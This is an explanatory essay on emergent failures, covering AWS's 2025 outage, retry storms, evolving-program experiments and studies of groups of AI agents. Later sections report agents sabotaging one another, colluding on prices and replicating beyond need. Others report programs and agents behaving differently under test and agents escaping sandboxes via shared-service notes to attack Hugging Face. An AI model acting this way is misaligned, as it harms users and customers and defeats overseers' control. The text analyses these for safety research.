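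Suppose plan 99 is in effect and Enactor A picks up plan 100. It checks once that its plan is newer, but then runs into long delays while applying it. By the time it reaches DynamoDB's main address, Enactor B has applied plan 150 everywhere. Enactor A does not check again, so it replaces plan 150 with plan 100. Enactor B then cleans up by deleting all plans much older than its own, including plan 100, which is now in use.

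These plan numbers are invented, but AWS describes the same sequence of events. These events left DynamoDB's main address in that region with no machines behind it and the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. As on the Arpanet, the machines had acted on an incorrect comparison of which of two items was newer.

Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began, but disruption continued for nearly 12 more hours. An AWS management program must regularly renew a "lease" on each physical server for that server to take on new work. Many leases had lapsed while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It had no established recovery procedure for this,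 and new servers started becoming available again only after engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program.

A later problem came from the system that checks whether servers are healthy. It tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, failed them, and then passed them once the settings arrived. Healthy servers therefore repeatedly went out of service and came back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic safeguard that removed still more working capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers restored that capacity by turning the safeguard off.

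### An overload that feeds itself

A queue like the one for leases can become stuck when servers repeat their requests. Suppose a manager program handles 100 lease requests per second in order of arrival. A server that waits five minutes without an answer sends a new request, but its old one stays in the queue and the manager still has to process it.

If 50,000 servers request leases at once, 30,000 get them in the first five minutes. The other 20,000 then send new requests, but the manager spends 200 seconds processing their expired requests before it reaches the new ones. All the servers have leases after 800 seconds, compared with 500 if no request had expired.

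If 70,000 servers request leases at once, 30,000 again get them in the first five minutes. But the manager then needs 400 seconds to work through the other 40,000 requests, which have expired, and the new requests queued behind them expire after 300 seconds. From then on, every request expires before the manager reaches it. The queue grows by 10,000 requests every five minutes, and the remaining 40,000 servers never get leases.

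The tipping point in this example is 60,000 servers. A test with 50,000 would succeed and give little warning that a larger group might never recover. If the manager could skip expired requests, all 70,000 servers would have leases after 700 seconds. Emptying the queue once would also work, because the manager could handle the 40,000 servers still waiting.

Engineers call such a flood of repeated requests a retry storm. It can affect any shared service, including a job queue used by AI agents. Retries also multiply when one service depends on another. If each of three services in a chain makes up to three attempts, one user request can lead to 27 attempts at the last step.

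The lease example is a metastable failure, like the overloaded server with 80 clients described earlier. Bronson and colleagues distinguish the trigger that starts such a failure from the feedback that keeps it going, and regard the feedback as the root cause. Many different triggers can start the same feedback, so preventing one of them gives little protection. The researchers also describe a vulnerable state, in which a system works normally but a large enough shock would make it fail in this way. Operators often choose to run systems in this state because it uses the machines more fully.

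For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They judged that such failures had caused at least four of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade. They distinguished triggers that add work from those that reduce capacity, and applied the same distinction to the feedback that sustains a failure. In the 2025 outage, the lease queue added work and the health checks reduced capacity.

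Jeffrey Mogul had proposed a broader classification in *Emergent (Mis)behavior vs. Complex Software Systems* (2006). He was interested in behaviour that nobody can predict by analysing anything simpler than the whole system. His categories include:

- **Thrashing**, in which competition for a resource uses up so much effort that little useful work gets done.
- **Unwanted synchronisation**, in which machines that should act at different times act together, as when the Xerox machines all restarted at once.
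- **Unwanted oscillation**, in which a system swings between states, as the AWS health checks did.
- **Deadlock**, in which each part waits for another and nothing moves.
- **Livelock**, in which the parts keep working without making progress. The Arpanet's endless updates come close to this.
- **Phase change**, in which a small change in conditions abruptly alters how the whole system behaves.

The categories help engineers recognise a problem and look for known fixes, but do not let them predict which problem a new system will have. Some failures fit more than one category. For instance, the stuck lease queue is a livelock, but it also has a tipping point, like a phase change.

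### Which remedies have support

The best-supported remedy is to remove the work that keeps a failure going. The Arpanet recovered when the IMPs ignored one machine's updates, and AT&T stabilised its network by temporarily stopping signalling traffic on its backup links, before it had found the faulty code. AWS's lease system collapsed after the original fault had been repaired, and it recovered only after engineers reduced its incoming work and cleared its queues.

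A limit set in advance has to apply to the activity that can grow out of control. The Arpanet limited new updates but not repeated ones, and the fund's selling program limited its share of trading but not its effect on the price. AWS plans to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue, to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and to test how its lease system recovers. These plans address the failures AWS found, but it published its summary before it could report whether they work.

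Automatic shutdown is riskier. Rosen wanted IMPs to detect when an important process was using too many resources and stop themselves, so that operators could restart them all quickly. He added that the detection should not be prone to false alarms. This matters because a false alarm can take working machines out of service, as AWS's health checks did during an outage.

In markets, CME Group credits the five-second pause with giving buyers time to return. The recovery's timing is consistent with that, but it also coincided with the new labels on delayed trade reports, so Aldrich and colleagues left open how much the pause contributed. Slower selling might also help. In the simulations in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), longer gaps between a large seller's orders made a crash less likely at every order size tested. The modellers had to assume how often the real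 seller placed orders, so the result supports slower selling in general but does not establish a safe speed.

### What incident reports leave out

AWS commits to publishing summaries only of events with broad and significant customer impact, and its public list contains 18 summaries from 2011 to 2025. The finding that four of 15 major outages were metastable is therefore biased towards failures, as the case reports about worms are.

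In its detailed report, AWS calls the interaction between its two Enactors unlikely, but does not say how often one had fallen behind without causing harm, or why one was so slow that night. Without those facts, designers outside AWS cannot estimate how likely the failure was beforehand.

Rosen reports that the Arpanet's failure was the first of its kind in the 18 months that the routing method had been running. If such failures occur independently and at a constant average rate, that single event gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of about one every 60 years to nearly four a year.

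## Experiments with evolving programs

Researchers evolve programs inside a simulated machine, where the programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processor time. These programs have often developed behaviour that nobody programmed. The researchers can repeat a run a thousand times and change one condition at a time, whereas the Arpanet's engineers had only one routing failure in 18 months to study.

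### Copying, errors and competition

Evolution needs copying, variation among the copies, and competition in which some variants do better than others. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that none of this requires living things, so it can happen inside a computer. In some experiments, researchers score every program and copy the best ones, much as breeders choose horses. In others, the programs copy themselves into a limited space without being scored, and those that leave the most copies become common.

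Selection can spread a change through a population of programs even if the change gives only a small advantage in copying. Suppose that memory holds a fixed number of programs, and that one in 1,000 carries a change that lets it make 10% more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of changed to unchanged programs then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and the changed programs make up half the population after about 73 generations. This calculation depends only on how fast the programs are copied, not on what else the change does or whether the designer would have wanted it.

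### Tierra

Tom Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built a simulated computer called Tierra, whose memory held about 60,000 instructions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he started it with one handwritten program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The copies took turns using the processor. When memory was about 80% full, Tierra began deleting programs, mainly the oldest and those that had caused the most errors. It also flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 of the first copies contained an error.

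Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions that Tierra executed, and a single flipped bit could create one. The original program found its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, and another marker showed where its copying routine began. Changing one bit of that marker made it identical to the end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced an offspring of that length, which lacked the copying routine.

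This offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra only stopped programs from overwriting one another, and any program could read or run its neighbours' code. The short program therefore became a parasite, using a neighbour's routine to copy itself. When full-length programs became scarce, the parasites could no longer find a routine to use and died off, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

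Programs of 79 instructions that resisted the parasites then appeared, and later a 51-instruction parasite evolved that got round the resistance. Other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took control of its processor and used it to make more copies of themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants could reproduce only beside similar programs, because neighbours passed control of their processors to one another. Cheats of 27 instructions then evolved that took over the processors during these exchanges.

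Ray had written none of this. According to Lehman and colleagues, he expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but it produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing. "Innovation was the surprising thing," he told the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger.

Someone who had read Tierra's rules closely might have predicted the parasites, because the rules let any program run another's code. The later steps would have been much harder to predict, since each depended on which programs had already evolved.

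In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports several runs that favoured small programs and differed only in their random numbers. The programs shrank in every run, as one would expect, but they stopped shrinking at different sizes, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the original. Someone who had observed one run could have predicted that the programs would shrink in the next, but not their final size.

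### The programs that passed Ofria's test

In a later system called Avida, programs that perform certain computing tasks receive extra processor time and so copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He wanted to study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and such changes would have confused the results.

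Ofria made Avida pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. He expected copying rates to stop rising, and at first they did, but then they began to climb again.

The test environment gave every program the same inputs. Some programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else. They were not aware of being tested. Ofria's filter removed the mutants that were visibly faster, so the only fast mutants left were those that happened to stop copying when they received the test inputs.

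He then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution that programs met in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed then copied themselves faster.

Even a much stricter test could have failed in this way. If it caught 99 of every 100 fast mutants, ten in every 1,000 would still get through. Because the test ran only when a mutation occurred, exact copies of those ten would not be tested.

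Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because he measured copying rates in the experiment itself. The same approach is less attractive for AI models that recognise tests, because a dangerous fault would be discovered only in real use.

The story is a first-hand account, but it omits how many runs Ofria made and how many went wrong. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for publication, so the collection cannot show how common such surprises are.

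In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) evolved 32-byte programs in the machine language of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Each program first had to evaluate a polynomial, such as x² + 1, for several values of x. Passing this test made it more likely to run together with another program, which was its chance to copy itself. In some runs, the researchers reduced this advantage for programs that took many steps to answer.

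During the test, one of the processor's storage slots held x, which was zero only one time in 16. When two programs ran together, the slot always started at zero. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to check this slot and stop early only if it was not zero. Across 100 runs at each of eight penalty levels, this behaviour was more common when the penalty for extra steps was higher, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

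These programs still had to give the right answers, so they were not cheating. They saved steps in the test and kept their copying code for when it was useful. But their evolution shows that even a test that works as intended can produce programs that behave differently inside and outside it, if the two settings differ consistently and the programs benefit from responding to the difference.

### When the score is not the goal

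Cicala and colleagues rewarded programs for solving tasks, but the number of solved tasks fell when the first good replicators spread. Those replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for solving tasks, and they overwrote programs that could solve them. The number of solved tasks recovered only after more compact replicators evolved.

The compact replicators relied on a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. When the researchers removed that instruction and closely related ones, programs evolved a longer loop that copied one byte at a time. The loop took much longer to spread, so removing the instructions delayed compact copying but did not prevent it.

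Scoring programs directly can also produce unwelcome results. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and favours versions that pass more tests. It once changed a sorting program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, one program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the faulty scoring system then gave it and all its competitors perfect marks. When researchers limited how much processor time programs could use, some programs evolved to sleep forever.

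The researchers had to see each failure before they could correct the test that allowed it. Once they had corrected the tests, GenProg produced working repairs. The original tests could fairly be called badly written, but their loopholes look more obvious afterwards than they did when somebody wrote the tests.

A reasonable score can still produce bad results if selection acts only on the next few generations. In one experiment, researchers let programs evolve their own mutation rate, expecting better results, but mutation stopped entirely. Most mutations are harmful, so programs that avoided them did better in the short run, but the population could then no longer improve.

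### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray began with a program that could already copy itself, whereas Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random bytes. They filled a simulated memory with 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and separated the halves again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but the experiment did not score them, and the language had no command for copying a whole program.

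Self-replicating programs took over within 16,000 epochs in about 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the contents of memory, since many copies of one program compress far more than random bytes do. They also made 1,000 runs under each of three other conditions.

| Starting point | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
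| Random programs, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs plus one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

The short runs tested whether replicators had been present from the start by chance. A replicator placed in a run deliberately took over 22% of the time, so the three takeovers in 1,000 short runs suggest that about 14 of them began with a replicator, far too few to explain some 400 takeovers. Replicators also arose in runs without mutation, so random changes were not necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

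Whether replicators appeared by chance depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth that allowed a one-byte replicator, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none appeared by chance. They designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none appeared even after billions of executions. A handwritten replicator spread readily in both SUBLEQ and the variant, so a designer who saw no replicators appear would have been wrong to conclude that the system could not support them.

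*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the 2024 result to the earlier work of Nils Barricelli, whose self-copying structures also arose from simple local rules. Cicala and colleagues again obtained replicators from random Z80 code, but their team overlaps with the 2024 team, so their result is not a fully independent check.

The 2024 explanation has held up less well than the result. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a team that includes two authors of the earlier paper, built a detector that recognises a replicator as soon as it appears, whether or not it spreads. They counted how many programs they had to check, on average, before finding the first one:

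- Letting programs interact required about 5 million.
- Drawing completely random programs required 29 million.
- Drawing random programs in which about half the bytes were instructions required 450,000.
- Counting one further useful byte value among the instructions reduced this to 94,000.

Interaction is therefore not especially effective at finding replicators. The comparison somewhat favours random drawing, because the researchers chose the mix of bytes knowing what a replicator needs. When they instead mutated existing programs at rates like those in the interacting system, with all byte values equally likely, they had to check at least 200 million programs.

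Knierim and colleagues also found that replicators need interaction to spread. When they blocked programs from building long sequences out of pieces copied earlier, replicators still appeared, with only a modest delay under most limits, but did not take over. Designers therefore face separate problems in preventing replicators from appearing and from spreading, and in this system it was easier to prevent them from spreading.

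### Why ordinary software is different

Ray gave three reasons for using a simulated machine. He worried that programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to remove because they kept changing. Tierra's programs were only data to the computer that ran the simulation. He also wanted to be able to move the system to new computers when the old ones became obsolete. And he doubted that real machine code could evolve much, because almost any random change would break it. Tierra's language had only 32 instructions, while a processor with 32-bit instructions has more than four billion possible ones. Its programs also found code by searching for markers instead of using exact addresses, which a small change would make wrong.

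Ordinary software tolerates random changes somewhat better than Ray thought. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) tested this by randomly copying, deleting or swapping pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed all their tests. Weak tests explain only part of this tolerance, because sorting programs whose tests exercised every line still passed after 21% to 30% of the changes. But rearranging existing code is less disruptive than flipping random bits, which can produce new instructions.

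Damage accumulates quickly if nothing removes broken programs. If each change independently had a 36.8% chance of being harmless, only about one program in 22,000 would survive ten changes. Schulte and colleagues avoided this by discarding broken versions after every change, and produced working sorting programs 250 changes away from the original. Natural selection among self-replicating programs would discard broken copies in a similar way. However, most of the harmless changes they examined in one sorting program, such as altering the spacing of the output or repeating a calculation, made little practical difference.

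The Z80 experiments used a real machine language, but made it easy for programs to survive and copy themselves. In the 2024 version, any address outside a program's small memory wrapped round to another part of it, so the program could not crash the system. Every program also received a partner's memory to write on. A worm, by contrast, has to get into another machine before it can copy itself there, and its code is normally copied without errors, so selection has little variation to act on. The damaged copy that Shoch and Hupp suspected at Xerox was no improvement on the original worm and seems only to have crashed the machines it reached.

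## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Programs in Tierra and Avida changed only when a copy contained an error, and a useful change took many generations to spread. AI agents can change what they do within minutes, because they read what other agents have written and write new programs in response. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments on how groups of agents behave and whether agents copy themselves without being asked.

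### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In August 2026 Anthropic published a set of experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one, three copies of the same model had to rewrite a Python program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. The languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and the researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

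Each of the three agents was trying to finish an ordinary job, but at most one could succeed. With every model, the agents soon treated the interference as deliberate and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and planted code disguised as another agent's work. Some of their code was self-replicating.

A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a settlement. The other runs remained unresolved. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models at the time, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or remained unresolved.

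These figures cover only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can also take forceful action faster, and concludes that capability and cooperation do not reliably improve together.

Even a truce could leave users without what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language performed best. The Rust agent's written reasoning shows it looking for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers then agreed to abandon their assigned jobs, so two of three real users would have returned to unfinished projects. In many of the peaceful runs, though, the agents asked a human to step in, which is closer to what most users would want.

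Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, so the situation is plausible. But the researchers built a conflict into every run and gave the agents enough access to lock one another out. The results show what can happen in such a conflict, but not how often one arises.

### A flooded queue and a fixed price

In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place in the queue 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

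An agent that sends requests more often than the others can be served before them, but if they all do it, the requests use up the capacity, much as they did in AWS's lease system. Engineers wrote the rule for repeating requests in that system, but these agents wrote their own, so nobody could have found it by inspecting their software beforehand. The figures come from a single run, so they show how bad a flood of requests can become but not how bad it usually is.

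The researchers also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. All the agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, competition drives the price down almost to cost. Suppose the product costs 10 and four sellers share 100 customers equally at a price of 15. Each seller earns 125. If one cuts its price to 14, it attracts every customer and earns 400, so the others have to cut their prices too, until hardly any profit is left.

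The agents colluded to avoid this outcome. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices exactly by reading a public list. A designer who checked each agent separately would have found it pursuing profit as instructed, even though customers were paying more than competing sellers would have charged.

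Agents also converged on one strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores higher by betraying the other, but both score higher if neither betrays than if both do. This time they all betrayed one another at the same moment, and their total rewards collapsed. So a designer may be able to predict that identical agents will act alike, but not whether they will cooperate.

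### Why identical models fail together

Some of the similarities were harmless. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their part of the project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a third experiment, researchers asked agents to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those working on similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

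Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around the model and the information they have received. If all three are the same or nearly the same, the agents will usually make similar choices, including similar mistakes.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any day, and its staff can deal with 20 mistakes a day. If the mistakes are independent, there are about ten a day, and more than 20 only about once every two years. If the agents are identical and all face the same situation, nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 1,000 fail. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, and the company would measure the same failure rate by testing one agent.

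Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and developers. It still expects them to resemble one another more than people do. A random delay, like the one that stopped the Xerox machines from all restarting at once, can prevent some collisions, but it does not help when every agent misjudges the same risk.

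Anderson describes two ways many agents could go wrong together. They could influence one another, or they could all encounter the same trigger in something they share, such as a popular website or a company's main code repository. Anderson recommends that any AI system monitoring a group of agents use a different model from theirs, ideally from a different family, because a monitor built on the same model may share the fault it is supposed to detect.

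A group can also perform worse than a single agent that has all the group's information. Anthropic's researchers divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong choice, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. After a discussion, groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. Agents either failed to share what only they knew or did not press the point once the others seemed to agree.

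Training agents to trust one another more would help a group use a fact that only one member knows, but it would also make the group easier to deceive. In a separate test, an agent had to make decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

### Replication that nobody asked for

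Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents would copy themselves while doing routine maintenance. Each agent ran as a service on Kubernetes, software that manages copies of programs across a group of machines. The researchers tested 21 models and versions of models, ten times on each of two tasks whose instructions didn't mention replication.

In the first task, demand for the agent's service surged and the agent had to bring its response time back to normal. Adding copies is a legitimate way to do this, and three were enough. The researchers therefore measured the agent's overuse rate, the share of trials in which it made more copies than the job required, and not just whether it replicated. They also counted the total number of copies.

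In the second task, the agent was instructed to keep a service available while an automatic process kept removing copies of it to save resources. The researchers recorded an escape if the agent set up a separate service that had at least three copies and was not being shrunk by the process.

The overuse rates of eight of the models show how much the results depended on the task:

| Model | Overuse under heavy demand | Overuse when the service was shrinking |
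|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32b | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

A designer who had seen only the first task would have considered the two Claude models the safest of the eight. In the second task, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest overuse rate of all 21 models, and it escaped in 40% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most copies, 90 in ten trials, but escaped in only two of those trials.

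The zero overuse counts for Qwen-2.5-72b and QwQ-32b in the second task are weaker evidence of restraint than they appear. In a published log, Qwen-2.5-72b repeatedly asked for nine copies inside the service that was being cut, yet its count is still zero. The measure seems to have included extra copies only when an agent put them in a new service.

An overuse rate also doesn't measure how serious the overuse was. Under heavy demand, GPT-4o exceeded the limit in only one of ten trials, but it made 38 copies across the ten, and at least 11 of them must have come from that one trial.

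Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". In the first task, 14 of the 21 agents exceeded the limit at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials. In the second, 11 exceeded it at least once and eight in at least half of their trials. With only ten trials, chance could also have affected these counts considerably. An agent that exceeded the limit a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of never doing so in ten trials.

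The researchers then repeated the first task with four models and told them not to use any of the cluster's resources. Under this ban, o4-mini replicated in 20% of trials, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating. Qwen3-32b still replicated in 90% of trials. The paper describes the Claude models as complying perfectly, but its figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 replicated in every trial, though never beyond three copies.

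When the researchers added a warning that a failing agent would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini's replication rate rose from 20% to 30%, and its overuse rate from zero to 20%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a worrying sign that self-preservation can override a rule. The changes amount to one more trial with replication and two more with overuse, which is too little evidence for that conclusion. The other three models replicated no more often under the threat than under the ban alone.

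No one has independently checked these results. The first task had already appeared in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), with the same figures. The second task also appears with the same figures in the next edition of that report, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026). All three publications come from one laboratory and report one set of experiments. The 2026 edition covers newer models for other risks, but its replication results are only for models released in 2024 and 2025.

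The laboratory's own assessment is also unclear. The summary of the 2025 edition puts most models in the lowest of three risk zones for replication, but the chapter on replication puts AI agents in the middle zone.

### Replication as the assigned task

Other researchers have told agents to replicate and measured whether they could. Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could complete the whole process, according to Zhang and colleagues. Palisade Research published another such test in May 2026, and researchers in Toronto presented a prototype worm in June.

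Tests of ability don't measure what an agent does unasked. Under heavy demand, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b both made working copies in every trial, so they would have scored equally on a test of ability, even though one never made more copies than it needed and the other always did.

Critics of instructed tests object that the targets are too easy. Success against a machine that researchers have left open shows that an agent can carry out the steps, but not how many real machines it could reach. Hardware requirements also limit the number of suitable targets. In the Shanghai experiments, each copy of an open model (one whose files anybody can download) had four specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If one machine in 100 had a weakness that an agent could use, and one in 100 of those could run the model, only one machine in 10,000 would be a suitable target.

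The critics' other objection is that model files are so large that copying one is slow and defenders have a good chance of noticing it. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and would take more than three hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second, whereas the Slammer worm fitted into a single network packet.

Size does less to slow the copying of small models. A model with eight billion parameters would take about 21 minutes to copy over the same connection, and the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 replicated in at least 80% of trials under heavy demand. An agent that runs on a closed model copies only its own software and settings, and its copies use the developer's model over the network. But the developer can stop all of them by cutting off their access.

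### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

Agents can also spread beliefs and goals without copying any software. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to promote them to other agents. They used a language model to develop ideas that spread well, then tested them in two settings.

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them tried to persuade the others to adopt an idea. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread in groups using most of the models tested. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent and had to rely on that agent to persuade the rest.

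Agents that adopted the idea of AI dominance often dropped their assigned work but seldom did anything seriously harmful. In one of 20 trials, they went as far as probing the cloud system they were running on.

In the second setting, agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Some ideas survived ten such meetings, but many changed. For example, a message about American dominance became a note about the type of computer system the agents ran on. It kept spreading just as well without its original content, so someone could have correctly predicted how many agents would end up with the message but been wrong about its content.

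Instructions to perform a particular action changed less. An agent that had adopted them passed them on in about half of its meetings. At that rate, the reproduction number is above one only if each agent with the instructions meets more than two agents that have not yet adopted them.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's standing instructions, stopped the spread completely in the second setting. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop ideas that would overcome it. The warned agent often also persuaded the carrier to delete the idea. Agents with a job were less susceptible than idle ones, mainly because carriers focused on their tasks and failed to pass the idea on.

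Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a small imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The same methods failed to produce an idea that spread there, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such ideas but no sign that any had been very successful. They conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

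Agents can become safer by learning from one another. Liu and colleagues let agents use Moltbook for 48 hours and rewrite their own standing instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tested each with 30 prompt injections in web pages. The number of successful attacks fell for every model, from 16 to ten for the most vulnerable. The researchers attribute this to the many posts about security on Moltbook at the time, so a network with posts on other subjects might have had a different effect.

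Anderson suggests that ideas may have spread weakly in *Mind Viruses* partly because it is hard to simulate the kinds of ideas that would arise among real agents. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, some agents justified continuing an attack on the grounds that others were already taking part, an argument nobody had designed to spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues also optimised their ideas mainly for two models, so their results may understate what could spread among other models.

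They warn that an idea might be hard to remove once it is common, because agents that still carry it could pass it back to agents that have been reset. The Arpanet's engineers had the same problem when they restarted one machine at a time.

### Larger groups

Anthropic also varied the size of a group, giving between 10 and 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. Its researchers measured what share of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the finished program. The share fell as the groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents using these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but completed few of them. Anyone who expected groups of 80 to do as well as groups of ten would have overestimated the share.

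Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its work. The researchers tried three sets of instructions, including one that put a single agent in charge. These made little difference, so a designer's choice of model mattered more than how the agents were organised.

A group's results can also differ from those of agents working alone, even when its efficiency is similar. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately had found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. The two methods were about equally efficient in the parts of the code that both had searched. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the separate agents' results would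 have been a poor guide to which flaws the group would find.

Small experiments are least informative about rare events. For each model, the 120 runs of the experiment with conflicting instructions totalled 1,440 hours of work by individual agents. If some dangerous behaviour occurred on average once in 10,000 such hours, the chance of seeing it in those runs would be only about 13%, but a company running 10,000 agents at once would see it about once an hour.

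## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI test, each meant to work alone, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in their tests had also acted against real organisations. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests.

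### Notes in a shared service

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, restricted environments meant to stop programs from affecting anything outside. Many had no direct connection to the Internet. Agents could still install software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network, and because they shared this service, one agent could leave a file there for another to read.

OpenAI traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in training needed a protein data file it could not reach. It left a note asking any agent with the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own. By 26 May, some had used information from the notes to reach the Internet. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden connections.

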